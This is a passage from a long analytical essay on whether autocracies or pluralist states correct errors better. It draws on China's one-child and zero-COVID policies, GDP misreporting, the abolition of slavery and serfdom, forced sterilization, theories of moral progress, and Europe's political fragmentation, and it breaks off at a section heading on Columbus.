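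How freely local governments experiment also depends on the leadership. The number of new trials peaked at 76 in 2013, the year after Xi Jinping took power, and had nearly halved by 2020. Luo, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, studied 3.7 million policy documents and found that after 2013 local governments became twice as likely to copy central directives word for word. Officials had previously improved their chances of promotion by inventing policies, but now they did so by obeying quickly. Some provinces with little wind built wind farms on Beijing's orders. *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* argues that experimentation has not necessarily declined under Xi but has changed from a choice into an obligation. That would still be a loss, because officials who are required to experiment have little reason to report failures.

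### The one-child policy, 1980–2015

In September 1980 the Communist Party asked couples across China to have only one child. Births per woman had already fallen from nearly 6 in 1970 to below 3, but a group led by the missile scientist Song Jian had projected that the population could pass 4 billion within a century. The harm was visible by 1983, when doctors carried out about 21 million sterilizations and 14 million abortions, many under pressure from officials. In 1984 the government began to let many rural couples have a second child if the first was a girl. Families also aborted or abandoned daughters. By the mid-2000s about 120 boys were born for every 100 girls, compared with a normal figure of about 105, and the 2020 census counted 35 million more men than women.

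China's leaders accepted forced abortion as a means of enforcing the one-child policy, so they did not count it as a failure. By their own standards, the policy became unnecessary in the early 1990s, when births fell below about 2.1 per woman, the level that keeps a population stable. Officials doubted that births were so low. The 2000 census implied about 1.2 births per woman, but the family planning authorities used 1.8, arguing that families were hiding children. Some were, just as some villages had hidden grain in 1959, so officials could again dismiss accurate figures as concealment.

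In 1985 the Chinese government began an experiment in Yicheng, a rural county in Shanxi, letting couples have two children if they married late and waited between births. Yicheng's population grew by about 21 percent between 1982 and 2000, compared with 25 percent for the country. The experiment showed that a milder rule than the one-child policy could work, but no leader adopted it nationally for almost thirty years. A group of demographers petitioned for a change in 2004, but that had no effect either.

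China changed its one-child policy after the working-age population began to shrink in 2012. The next year the government merged the family planning commission into the health ministry, which weakened an organization with about half a million staff and a large income from fines. In November 2013 it allowed a second child to couples in which either partner was an only child, and in October 2015 it announced that all couples could have two. By then fertility had been below replacement for more than twenty years, and none of the three leaders who had taken office since 1980 had reversed the policy quickly. The delay had more to do with doctrine and an entrenched bureaucracy than with one ruler's stubbornness.

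China gave up little by ending its one-child policy, but doing so also repaired little. Births rose to about 18 million in 2016 and then fell to about 7.9 million in 2025. The policy explains only part of this fall, since South Korea and Taiwan have very low birth rates without ever having had such a limit. The party has never called the policy a mistake, and scholars disagree about how many births it prevented. The government claims 400 million. Martin Whyte, Wang Feng and Cai Yong, in *Challenging Myths about China's One-Child Policy* (2015), reject that figure because it includes much of the decline of the 1970s, while the demographer Daniel Goodkind has defended estimates of a similar size for all of China's birth limits since 1970.

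### The end of zero-COVID

Zero-COVID succeeded by its own standards for two years. China kept its reported deaths to about 5,000 up to late 2022 by testing whole cities and confining people to their homes, while the United States passed a million. The more contagious Omicron variant made this much harder. In the spring of 2022 Shanghai confined most of its 25 million people for about two months, and many ran short of food or could not reach a hospital. In May the head of the World Health Organization said the policy was not sustainable, and Chinese censors removed his remarks.

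That same month, researchers led from Fudan University in Shanghai estimated in *Nature Medicine* that an uncontrolled Omicron wave would kill about 1.55 million people, and that vaccinating the unvaccinated elderly could prevent more than half of those deaths. The government therefore had seven months' warning that it needed to vaccinate the elderly before it reopened. Yet in November only about two-thirds of people over 80 were fully vaccinated, and only 40 percent had received a booster.

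The Chinese government eased some Covid rules on 11 November 2022, but reported infections then reached a record of about 40,000 a day. On 24 November an apartment fire in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had trapped the victims, which officials denied. Protests followed in many cities, and some of the crowd in Shanghai called on Xi to resign. On 7 December the government dropped most of the restrictions. It is hard to say how much the protests influenced that decision, because officials were already losing control of the virus in Beijing and local governments were running out of money for testing.

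The harm from zero COVID had been plain for about eight months, and reversing the policy took about four weeks. No one could veto Xi's decision. But the country reopened in winter, with many old people unprotected and too few antiviral drugs. The government reported about 83,000 deaths in hospitals by early February 2023. *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023* (Zhanwei Du and colleagues, 2023) put the total at about 1.4 million. *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Hong Xiao and colleagues, 2023) estimated 1.87 million excess deaths in two months, with a range from 0.7 to 4.4 million. The second study had to rely on university obituaries and internet searches because the government did not publish the necessary death records.

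Most countries had many COVID deaths whenever they lifted controls, so China's abrupt reopening did not cause all of the deaths that followed. The preventable deaths came from poor preparation in the months before. The policy probably made preparation harder, because an official who planned openly for reopening would have contradicted it. In February 2023 the party leadership declared a "decisive victory" over the disease, having again reversed a policy without admitting an error.

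### What exaggerated figures do to a ruler's own knowledge

Rulers also need reliable figures in ordinary years, and growth statistics allow a test of how far autocratic governments distort them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported output with the brightness of each country at night, as satellites recorded it. Places tend to become brighter as they grow richer, and a statistics office cannot easily fake a satellite image. Martinez estimated a relationship of this form:

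ln(output) = β × ln(light) + δ × autocracy × ln(light) + other terms

δ was positive, meaning that the same increase in light went with more reported growth in autocracies. If governments of all kinds reported honestly, δ should be close to zero. Martinez concludes that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary, which covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, gives the example of a government that reports true growth of 2 percent as 2.7 percent. At those rates, an economy that had grown by 49 percent over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70 percent.

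An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017), found that the gap was not explained by differences between autocracies and democracies in industry, urbanization and access to electricity, which could affect how much light growth produces. The gap was also larger in years of low growth and before elections. It appeared in investment and government spending, which rest on the state's own reports, and disappeared in exports and imports, which trading partners can check. This pattern is hard to explain without manipulation. *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (2019) finds that democracies over-report growth too, and that an overstatement of 1 percent tends to come before a rise of about 0.5 percent in support for the government.

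A ruler who orders exaggerated figures can keep the true ones for himself. But subordinates may also exaggerate to him, as Chinese provincial officials do when they report growth to Beijing. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, attributes this to the weight given to growth in promotions and to the lack of other sources of information, such as media exposure and protests. Satellite data cannot show whether the ruler ordered the exaggeration or his subordinates exaggerated to him.

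A ruler who knows that officials lie can discount what they tell him, but this works only if they all lie by the same amount. Suppose two provinces both report growth of 6 percent, when one actually grew by 6 percent and the other by only 3. A ruler who expects some exaggeration might assume 4.5 percent for both. He would then distrust the honest province and overlook the one in trouble. And if officials exaggerate more when the economy is weak, his figures are least accurate when he most needs them.

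A ruler can look for figures that officials haven't thought to fake. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party leader of Liaoning province, reportedly told the American ambassador that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending because the output figures were "man-made". This works until officials learn which figures the ruler is watching. By contrast, when the Soviet census of 1937 found far fewer people than Stalin had announced, the government suppressed it and had leading census officials shot. Their successors produced a larger number in 1939.

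### When a ruler dies in office

A bad economy often causes a change of leader, so simply comparing growth before and after the change cannot show how much the leader mattered. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders since the Second World War who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of such deaths does not depend on growth, so if leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around these deaths than around randomly chosen dates.

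Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, enough to make a country 16 percent richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. The effect came from autocracies and was strongest where no parties or legislature restrained the leader. They detected no effect in democracies.

Autocracies can change course when a ruler dies, but death comes at a random time and can make things worse as well as better. This kind of change also depends on rulers being mortal. Mao lived for fourteen years after he condemned household farming. Within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that freed about 1.2 million prisoners, but they kept the collective farms.

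William Easterly and Steven Pennings later showed that growth under a particular leader is a poor guide to what that leader contributed, because prices, wars and luck affect growth so much. This is consistent with Jones and Olken's work, which can show that leaders differ in their effect on growth but not which leaders were good for it. Admirers of an autocrat whose economy grew should therefore be more cautious about crediting the autocrat with that growth.

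Colleagues can also remove a ruler before he dies. In October 1964 the Soviet leadership dismissed Nikita Khrushchev, and within weeks it undid his division of the party into industrial and agricultural branches. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu argue that every autocrat depends on some group to stay in power, such as a party committee or the army. Members of that group can dismiss a leader who performs badly if they expect to keep their positions under a new one, but they will protect him whatever he does if they would lose their positions with him. The paper found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones.

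After Peng lost his post for opposing Mao at Lushan in 1959, Mao's other colleagues could see that they would lose theirs if they did the same. Deng's generation later tried to make the party less dependent on one man, and the constitution of 1982 limited the president to two terms. China removed that limit in 2018.

### Average results and the spread of results

If autocracies depend so heavily on the ruler, their results should vary more than those of democracies, as Sah's comparison with investment managers predicts. Heitor Almeida and Daniel Ferreira (2002) found in *Democracy and the Variability of Economic Performance* that growth rates and policies differed more among autocracies than among democracies. Both the fastest-growing countries and the worst failures were autocracies.

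Besley and Kudamatsu also start from the variety of autocracies, but they explain it by institutions as well as luck. They argue that a country may be able to keep a good autocracy beyond one ruler's lifetime if the people around the ruler can replace him. Sah would presumably answer that few autocracies meet this condition and that citizens cannot choose in advance to live in one that does.

Democracies probably also grow faster on average. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2019) estimated that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per head by about 20 percent in the long run. Earlier studies had often found little or no effect, so this result is less secure than the finding about the spread. If autocracies exaggerate their growth, studies that use official figures will understate any advantage democracies have.

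These data contain very little evidence about disasters like the Great Leap Forward. A sample of 130 countries over 50 years, with half of that time under autocracy, covers 3,250 years of autocratic rule. If a catastrophe on that scale happens on average once in that many years, the sample has a 37 percent chance of containing none and a 26 percent chance of containing two or more. Observing exactly one is consistent with a true rate five times as high or only a fortieth as high. Variation in growth in ordinary years cannot make up for this lack of evidence, because whatever makes one ruler's economy grow at 2 percent and another's at 5 percent may not be what makes a third ruler starve his country.

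Growth is also a poor measure of disasters such as China's famine. Income per head is averaged only over the living, so it leaves out the people who died. China's output fell steeply in 1961 and then recovered, so over a few decades the famine looks like a bad recession.

### Two judges and one plan

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and his fellow economist Joseph Stiglitz offered a way to think about preventing and repairing errors together. Suppose a judge approves a good plan with probability 0.8 and a bad plan with probability 0.3. A second, equally skilled judge decides independently. If the state requires both judges to approve, a good plan passes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it requires just one approval, a good plan fails only when both judges reject it, so it passes with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96.

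| Rule | Good plan passes | Bad plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges must agree | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| One judge decides alone | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Either judge suffices | 0.96 | 0.51 |

Each step down the table adds 0.16 to the chance that a good plan passes and 0.21 to the chance that a bad one does. If a proportion *s* of plans are good, a good plan gains *G* and a bad plan loses *L*, the step is worth taking when

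*s* × 0.16 × *G* > (1 − *s*) × 0.21 × *L*

When half of all plans are good, the gain must therefore be at least 1.31 times the loss. Because the condition is the same for both steps, a single judge deciding alone is never better than both the loosest rule and the strictest one. For a plan to reorganize all of a country's farms, the possible loss is so large that the strictest rule is clearly best. Mao moved toward a looser rule in 1958 by silencing Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who had been acting as second judges.

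Chinese policy trials combine the two rules. Any county willing to take the risk could begin household farming, but Beijing had to agree before it became national policy. The loose rule applies to local trials, where failure does less harm, and the strict rule applies to national policy, where failure does more. This arrangement is sensible as long as Beijing judges well. Beijing eventually judged household farming correctly, but for decades it misjudged Yicheng's two-child rule.

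However, a proposal to reverse a policy needs approval from the same bodies as any other plan. Suppose that a state has five bodies that can each block a decision, and that each approves a bad plan with probability 0.3 and a good reversal with probability 0.8. A bad plan gets past all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 percent, but a good reversal does so with probability 0.8⁵, or only about 33 percent. If someone proposes the reversal once a year, it takes three years on average to pass, compared with fifteen months when one body decides. Real delays can be much longer, because a body that profits from the error will block the reversal every year. Vetoes also give no protection against a danger that began before anyone needed permission for it.

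Doctors had known for decades that asbestos fibres cause fatal lung disease when the US Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, after ten years of work. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. Congress removed that requirement only in 2016. The agency banned the last type of asbestos still in use in 2024, thirty-three years after the court's decision.

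The delay did less harm than its length suggests because victims could also turn to the courts. They sued manufacturers in such numbers that most companies stopped using asbestos, and American consumption fell from about 800,000 tons in 1973 to a few hundred tons annually before the ban. Vetoes don't explain every such delay, since Russia and China, whose leaders face far fewer of them, still mine asbestos and use it in buildings.

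## Have pluralist states been better at correcting moral errors?

Famine is an easy test for a political system because almost everyone agrees that mass starvation is bad. Slavery and serfdom were harder to correct because the people who profited from them saw no moral error and the victims usually had no vote. According to Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, most premodern people saw slavery much as they saw poverty, as undesirable but inescapable.

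Governments of very different kinds abolished slavery or serfdom within a few decades of one another in the nineteenth century, so we can ask whether elections and a free press brought abolition sooner.

### The end of bondage in four countries

Britain had an elected Parliament and a fairly free press, though few people could vote. In 1787 twelve men, most of them Quakers, founded a society in London to campaign against the slave trade. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story two years later and toured the country to sell it. By 1792 about 390,000 people had signed petitions. The House of Commons voted that year to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled. Parliament didn't ban the trade until 1807, and it left slavery itself in place. Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* recounts that William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote that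 year that the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom.

Slaves in Jamaica rebelled in December 1831, and a reform of Parliament the next year removed many of slavery's defenders. In 1833 more than a million people signed petitions against slavery, and Parliament passed an emancipation act. The act made the freed people work for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for most of the week, an arrangement that lasted until 1838. The owners received £20 million, about 40 percent of a year's government spending.

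In the United States, opponents of slavery formed their first society in Philadelphia in 1775. The northern states began to end slavery over the next thirty years, mostly by freeing slaves' future children once they grew up. Southern states made it a crime to circulate antislavery writing, and from 1836 to 1844 the House of Representatives refused to discuss antislavery petitions. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 promising to stop slavery from spreading but not to abolish it where it existed. Southern states seceded anyway, and roughly 700,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865. The freed people gained citizenship and the men gained the vote, but President Andrew Johnson took back most of the land the army had distributed to them and returned it to its former owners.

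Russia had no lawful way to campaign against serfdom. When Alexander Radishchev published an attack on it in 1790, Catherine the Great had him sentenced to death, but sent him to Siberia instead. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 convinced many officials that serfdom was holding the country back. That year, Alexander II told the nobles of Moscow that it was better to abolish serfdom from above than to wait for it to abolish itself from below. He let committees of nobles discuss the terms but gave the serfs no say. His decree of 1861 gave them personal freedom, but they had to buy the land they farmed, often for more than it was worth, in payments spread over 49 years. The government collected these payments until 1907.

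Brazil had an emperor, an elected parliament and a lively press, but after 1881 only about 1 percent of its people could vote. British warships forced Brazil to stop importing slaves in 1850, and in 1871 parliament declared that slaves' future children would be free. A national antislavery society began campaigning in 1880. By 1887 slaves were leaving the plantations of São Paulo in large numbers, and army officers asked the government not to make them hunt runaways. Parliament abolished slavery in May 1888 with a law that had two short articles and gave nothing to either the owners or the freed people. Seyler and Silve find that owners' need for scarce labour and slaves' chances of escape both influenced which politicians joined the coalition for abolition.

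| Country | Who decided | Years of organized objection before emancipation | People freed | What they received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Parliament | 46 | 0.8 million | Nothing |
| United States | Voters, then armies | 90 | 4 million | Citizenship, and the vote for men |
| Russia | The Tsar | No lawful organization | 23 million | Land they had to pay for |
| Brazil | Parliament | 8 | 0.7 million | Nothing |

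Brazil was the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, so the eight years do not show that it corrected its error quickly. The figure is low because its national campaign started late.

### Does the form of government predict the timing?

A state's form of government is a poor predictor of when it abolished slavery or the slave trade. Denmark, an absolute monarchy, was the first European state to ban its own slave trade, in a decree of 1792 that took effect in 1803. Ahmed Bey, the ruler of Tunis, abolished slavery in 1846, nineteen years before the United States did. Studebaker (2019), in *How and Why Slavery Got Abolished*, points out that the Austrian, Russian and Ottoman empires also turned against bondage without being democracies. The United States had the widest electorate of the four countries in the table, but it freed its slaves 32 years later than Britain. By the 1840s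 nearly all white American men could vote, compared with about one man in five in England.

During those 32 years about 3 million people were in slavery in the United States at any one time, so the delay cost

3 million people × 32 years ≈ 100 million years of life in slavery

The same calculation for Russia, with about 22 million serfs and a delay of 28 years, gives about 600 million years of serfdom. Serfs usually lived with their families on land they farmed partly for themselves, so one can't equate a year of serfdom with a year of slavery. But the calculation shows that an autocracy could tolerate an error of this kind on an enormous scale before its ruler decided to end it.

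Adam Smith suggested in the 1760s that whether a state ends slavery depends on whether its lawmakers own slaves. In a republic, he told his students, the lawmakers are slave owners, so they will only strengthen the masters' authority. AdamSmithWorks' *Adam Smith on Slavery* adds that he did not trust monarchy, wealth or religion to end slavery either. He was too pessimistic, but his reasoning fits the American case well. Ten of the fifteen presidents before Lincoln had owned slaves, and in 1860 so did about three in ten free families in the states that seceded. In late 1861 Lincoln offered federal money to buy out the slave owners of Delaware, which had fewer than 1,800 slaves, but the state's legislature would not take up the plan. In Britain, by contrast, most voters owned no slaves and lived an ocean away from those they freed.

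An autocrat can overrule the owners of slaves or serfs if he doesn't depend on them too much. Alexander II overruled the nobles who owned Russia's serfs, though he let them keep much of the best land. But an autocrat can also restore slavery. France's revolutionary assembly abolished it throughout the French colonies in 1794, and Napoleon brought it back in 1802. A new republic finally abolished it in the remaining colonies in 1848.

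The autocrats may have got the idea of abolition from Britain. The historian Christopher Brown argued on the podcast 80,000 Hours that many civilizations had questioned slavery, and slaves had often attacked it, but only the British movement of the 1700s grew into a lasting moral campaign. Its influence then spread to other countries. Because such a movement arose only once, Brown thinks it was not inevitable. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he says the American Revolution created the conditions for it, because Americans and Britons blamed each other for slavery and so made it a political issue.

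Arguments made freely abroad did reach Russia and Tunis. From 1857 the exile Alexander Herzen printed a Russian newspaper in London, and the officials drafting the emancipation of the serfs read smuggled copies. A Russian journal gave its subscribers a translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* in 1858. The British consul in Tunis spent years urging Ahmed Bey to act against slavery. It is hard to tell how much difference any of this made, since Tsar Alexander II had also lost a war and feared a revolt. He may have corrected a moral error mainly because serfdom was failing by his own standard, the strength of the Russian state.

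Force also spread abolition, with or without a free press. Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rebelled in 1791 and founded Haiti in 1804 after defeating Napoleon's army. Macmillan's *Independence and Abolition* contrasts this with the United States, where independence created a liberal government that preserved slavery. Colonial elites elsewhere in the Americas considered both precedents when weighing independence, and moved toward it more slowly where the unfree population was largest.

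### Compulsory sterilization in the United States and Sweden

Elected governments have also adopted new moral errors on the advice of experts. In the early twentieth century many biologists and doctors believed that people they called feeble-minded would pass on their condition and burden future generations. In 1907 Indiana passed the first law allowing the state to sterilize such people without their consent, and about thirty other states followed.

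Courts struck down several of the early sterilization laws, so the American system began to correct this error. Then in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. The case concerned Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution who had become pregnant after being raped. The state claimed that she, her mother and her baby were all mentally deficient, but the baby later made her school's honour roll. After the ruling, states sterilized more people than before. American states sterilized over 60,000 people in total, about a third of them in California, and Oregon was still ordering the operation in 1981.

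Sweden passed its sterilization law in 1934 and widened it in 1941 to cover people with an "asocial way of life". Before the country began requiring consent in 1976, doctors sterilized about 63,000 people, more than nine in ten of them women. Some wanted the operation. Others agreed because officials made it a condition of an abortion or of release from an institution, so nobody can say exactly how many operations were compulsory. The major parties supported the law, as did leading social reformers, who saw it as part of building a welfare state. In 1997, articles by the journalist Maciej Zaremba caused a public scandal, and the government later paid compensation to about 1,600 people. Sweden still required people who changed their legal sex to be sterilized until 2013.

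Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000 people between 1934 and 1945, or some 35,000 a year, compared with fewer than 1,000 a year in the United States, which had about twice the population. As with grand planning schemes, a dictatorship took a belief that was common among experts everywhere and applied it much more forcefully. But only military defeat stopped the German programme, so we cannot infer from it how long the Nazis would have kept it. German officials had also learned from American laws, so ideas from open societies can make autocracies worse as well as better.

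Pluralist states did not always make this error. In 1931 the House of Commons voted 167 to 89 against considering a bill for voluntary sterilization, after Catholics and the labour movement opposed it. Fascist Italy and the Soviet Union never adopted compulsory sterilization. In the countries that did, the victims were mostly poor people and patients in institutions, whom politicians could safely ignore. The experts who might have spoken for them had recommended the policy.

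### How people learned that slavery was wrong

Experts and voters can share an error for decades before something changes their minds. In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) argues that people learned slavery was wrong mainly through what she calls contention, in which they challenge the rules they live under. Contention includes lawsuits, protest and revolution as well as argument.

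In the podcast interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute, 2018), Anderson explains why argument alone achieved so little. Powerful people both make the rules and judge whether they are fair, so they tend to judge in their own favour. Slave owners wrote volumes claiming that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers. The behaviour of slaves and workers was better evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

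Opponents of slavery had biases too. The French philosopher Condorcet accepted that slavery violated people's rights, but proposed a slow emancipation that would have kept many people enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once because their rights were also being violated. Anderson concludes that Condorcet accepted a delay for Black slaves that he would not accept for white women.

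Experience then corrected some of the abolitionists' beliefs. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, treats post-slavery societies in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as "experiments in living", or real-life trials of a moral principle. White abolitionists often expected freed people to keep working on plantations under close supervision. Freed people understood freedom differently, and by contesting the terms of their work they won more of it than many abolitionists would have given them.

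People can disagree about the results of such experiments. In Jamaica, sugar production fell by about half after emancipation, partly because many freed people preferred to farm their own plots. American slave owners cited the fall as proof that emancipation had failed, while for the people who now worked for themselves it was evidence of success. The experiment could correct beliefs only among those willing to count the freed people's preferences as part of the result.

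Anderson's account also seems to leave little hope for victims who cannot organize, such as animals, young children and people not yet born. Yet Britain passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, eleven years before it freed its slaves, although cattle could not campaign for it. Victims' resistance therefore can't be the only way to correct the bias of the powerful, though it is probably a very good one.

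On this account pluralism should help, because it makes most kinds of contention legal. British abolitionists could petition, publish and sue without the risk of exile that Radishchev faced. But a country that is pluralist for its citizens can still be a dictatorship for the people it enslaves. Slaves in the American South had none of the abolitionists' protections, and had to resist by running away, breaking tools or rebelling.

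### Could societies be making such errors now?

Swedish voters of the 1950s did not think their country was doing something terrible. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that every society, like 1950s Sweden, is probably committing a moral catastrophe without recognizing it. He defines a moral catastrophe as serious, large-scale wrongdoing shared by many members of society.

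His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society did terrible things while believing it had the right values. The Romans were proud of having abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people. It would be surprising if the present generation were the first to have no blind spots.

The second argument is about probability. A society might be badly wrong about abortion, prisons, farm animals, world poverty or future generations, and on many of these questions it could err in either direction. Suppose that it is 95 percent sure of being right about each of fifteen independent questions. The probability that it is right about all of them is then

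0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.46

so it is more likely than not to be wrong about at least one.

Williams thinks 46 percent is too high, because a full list would have more than fifteen items and some would be riskier. But the figure assumes that the errors are independent. If a society reaches all its moral views by the same method, it will tend to be right or wrong about them together. In the extreme case, the probability of being right about everything rises to 95 percent, but a society that is wrong about one is wrong about all fifteen. The inductive argument doesn't assume independence, and recent cases such as forced sterilization strengthen it because they happened in rich, well-educated democracies.

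Because nobody knows which practice is the catastrophe, Williams recommends preparing to correct errors in general. He argues that societies should treat intellectual progress, including progress in ethics, as urgent, save resources, and keep their laws easy to change, for instance by having them expire unless legislators renew them. He notes that a despotic government whose only aim is to stay in power will not reform itself in response to a moral discovery. But elected governments can block reform too. In early 1861, both houses of Congress passed the Corwin Amendment in the hope of preventing war. It would have barred the federal government from ever abolishing slavery and made that ban unamendable, but too few states ratified it.

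When laws are easy to change, moral corrections are also easy to reverse, a danger Williams does not discuss in connection with slavery. Napoleon could restore slavery quickly because nothing in French law stopped him. The Thirteenth Amendment is as hard to repeal as any other amendment, and few people wish it were easier. A society that does not know which of its values are mistaken has to decide how difficult it should be to change any of them, including the good ones.

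### Is moral progress only the winners' opinion?

All of this assumes that abolishing slavery was a correction, not just a change that later generations happened to like. *Whither Moral Progress?* describes how people who measure progress by how close earlier views were to their own will see progress even if views have followed a random walk.

A small model shows how. Suppose that a society has a yes-or-no view on each of many moral questions, and that each view has a 20 percent chance of flipping in any century. The expected share of views that people *t* centuries ago held in common with people today is

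½ × (1 + 0.6*ᵗ*)

This comes to 54 percent five centuries ago, 61 percent three centuries ago and 80 percent one century ago. Although nothing had improved, a historian would see humanity slowly approaching the truth. People in any other century would see the same pattern leading up to their own time.

*Vindicating Moral Progress* (Blog of the APA, 2021) argues that we can judge progress if we have plausible moral criteria and good evidence that a change met them. That is true, but a sceptic will ask why today's criteria should count. *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (Anderson, 2023) tries to avoid this problem by judging how the change came about. If people changed their views by reducing bias or trying out a new way of living, we have reason to think the new view is better, whatever it is.

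In *Trust the Process*, the philosopher Hanno Sauer (2025) doubts that a good process is enough. He points out that the Nazi officials who met at Wannsee in 1942 to organize the murder of Europe's Jews were also using experience to solve a problem. He is criticizing the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi, and Anderson can reply that her own method requires everyone affected to take part, which the officials did not allow. But a sceptic could then ask why everyone affected should have a say, and the answer is a moral principle.

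Sauer's own reply seems to me stronger than either of these.

He asks who thought slavery was acceptable. The slaves did not, and neither did the many free people who wanted to abolish it, so no whole society ever approved of it. He also proposes asking people who have tried both ways of life which they prefer. People who had been both enslaved and free overwhelmingly preferred freedom, without relying on the standards of later generations.

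Napoleon's France restored slavery, so Sauer goes too far when he says he knows of no society that gave it up and wanted it back. The case still supports his test, which relies on the preferences of people who have lived both ways. The men who restored slavery had never been slaves, and people in Saint-Domingue and Guadeloupe who had been both enslaved and free fought to stop them. A better objection is that people can hate being enslaved without thinking slavery wrong. Jamaica's Maroons, communities descended from escaped slaves, agreed in treaties of 1739 and 1740 to return new runaways to their owners. So the test establishes that slavery badly harmed people who never accepted it, but judging slavery wrong also requires assuming that their suffering counts, a much smaller assumption than the whole of modern morality. The test can't be applied to animals or future people, because they cannot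 report which life they prefer.

Nearly all countries have now outlawed slavery, which random drift would not produce. They may have done so because people came to recognize that slavery is wrong, but there are other possible explanations. Britain imposed part of the change with warships, and *Moral progress* (Sauer, Blunden and colleagues, 2021) describes theories on which liberal values spread because they make societies safer, richer and more cooperative. Those theories would explain why the values spread without showing that they are correct, although safety and cooperation are themselves reasons to prefer them.

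### When the majority will not listen

The evidence for pluralism is therefore weaker for moral errors than for famine. A free press and the right to organize let British abolitionists make their case publicly, and their arguments reached rulers who would have punished the same campaign in their own countries. But public argument does not guarantee a majority willing to act. American voters heard the case against slavery for decades, just as Indian voters heard about endemic hunger, and most of them had other priorities.

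A majority can also stop responding to an injustice after it has acted against it. From 1890 southern states used literacy tests, poll taxes and similar devices to take the vote away from Black citizens. In Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The Supreme Court allowed most of these devices, and Congress did nothing effective for two generations. Black Americans could still publish newspapers, bring lawsuits and organize in much of the country, though in the South they risked their lives by doing so. They used those freedoms for some seventy years before Congress passed the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

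## Do many independent states correct errors that a single unified state does not?

Black Americans who could not vote in the South were still free to leave. Between about 1910 and 1970, some six million of them moved north and west, where politicians had to compete for their votes. Some historians and economists think a similar freedom to leave did much to make Europe rich. Europe had no single ruler after the fall of Rome, so people could leave a government that rejected them or their ideas and try another.

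### The argument for a divided Europe

The economic historian Eric Jones gave this old idea its modern form in *The European Miracle* (1981). According to Five Books, he compared Europe with the Ottoman, Mughal and Chinese empires and asked why these advanced commercial societies had not industrialized first. Part of his answer was Europe's "states system", in which rulers competed with and copied one another.

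The geographer Jared Diamond compares China with Europe in *Disunity is strength* (Prospect, 1997). When China's court turned against ocean voyages in the 1430s, its decision applied to every shipyard in the country, whereas Columbus could go from one European patron to the next until one agreed to back his voyage west. The economic historian Joel Mokyr writes in VoxEU that rulers who clamped down on original thinkers lost them to other countries. In *Escape from Rome*, Walter Scheidel calls the lasting absence of a European empire after Rome the single most important precondition for modern economic growth. Rome had ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's people, and no later state ruled more than about 20 percent.

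These authors set out to explain economic growth, so they mostly discuss one kind of error, rejecting something useful. States also starve their farmers and enslave people, and it doesn't follow that competition between states corrects those errors too.

### The end of the Ming voyages

Between 1405 and 1433 the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. In Diamond's account, the palace eunuchs who ran the fleets then lost a power struggle, and their opponents stopped the voyages and dismantled the shipyards. Since China had no independent neighbour with shipyards of its own, nobody could reverse the decision.

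The decision to end the voyages was in fact much less sudden. In 1421 lightning burned down three new palace halls. The Yongle emperor took the fire as a warning from Heaven and asked his officials for criticism. They told him that the voyages were draining the country, so he suspended them, but he later jailed his critics and ordered another voyage in 1424. He died that year, and his son cancelled the voyages on taking the throne. His grandson sent out a last fleet in 1431. Officials could abolish the navy's posts and break up or convert its ships only after 1435, when the new emperor was eight years old. The policy changed direction five times in fourteen years, so the unified state could reverse itself. The outcome depended on who held power, as it did with household farming under Mao and Deng.

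Ending the voyages may not have been an error either. The emperor paid for the fleets from a treasury he shared with his ministries but kept the proceeds, and officials had to cut spending on things like disaster relief and irrigation to cover the cost. A Macmillan textbook says the fleets followed established routes for diplomatic purposes and were not voyages of discovery. Everdell's *A Global Mission Refused* also places them in a long-established trading region and dismisses the popular story that they reached America. So there is little reason to think that a few more voyages would have taken China across the Pacific.

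A better example of a lasting error is the ban on private overseas trade, which the first Ming emperor introduced in 1371 and the government did not relax until 1567. The ban turned merchants into smugglers, and pirates raided the coast heavily in the 1550s. The illegal trade kept Chinese seafaring going even after the central government ended its own fleets.

### Columbus and his patrons

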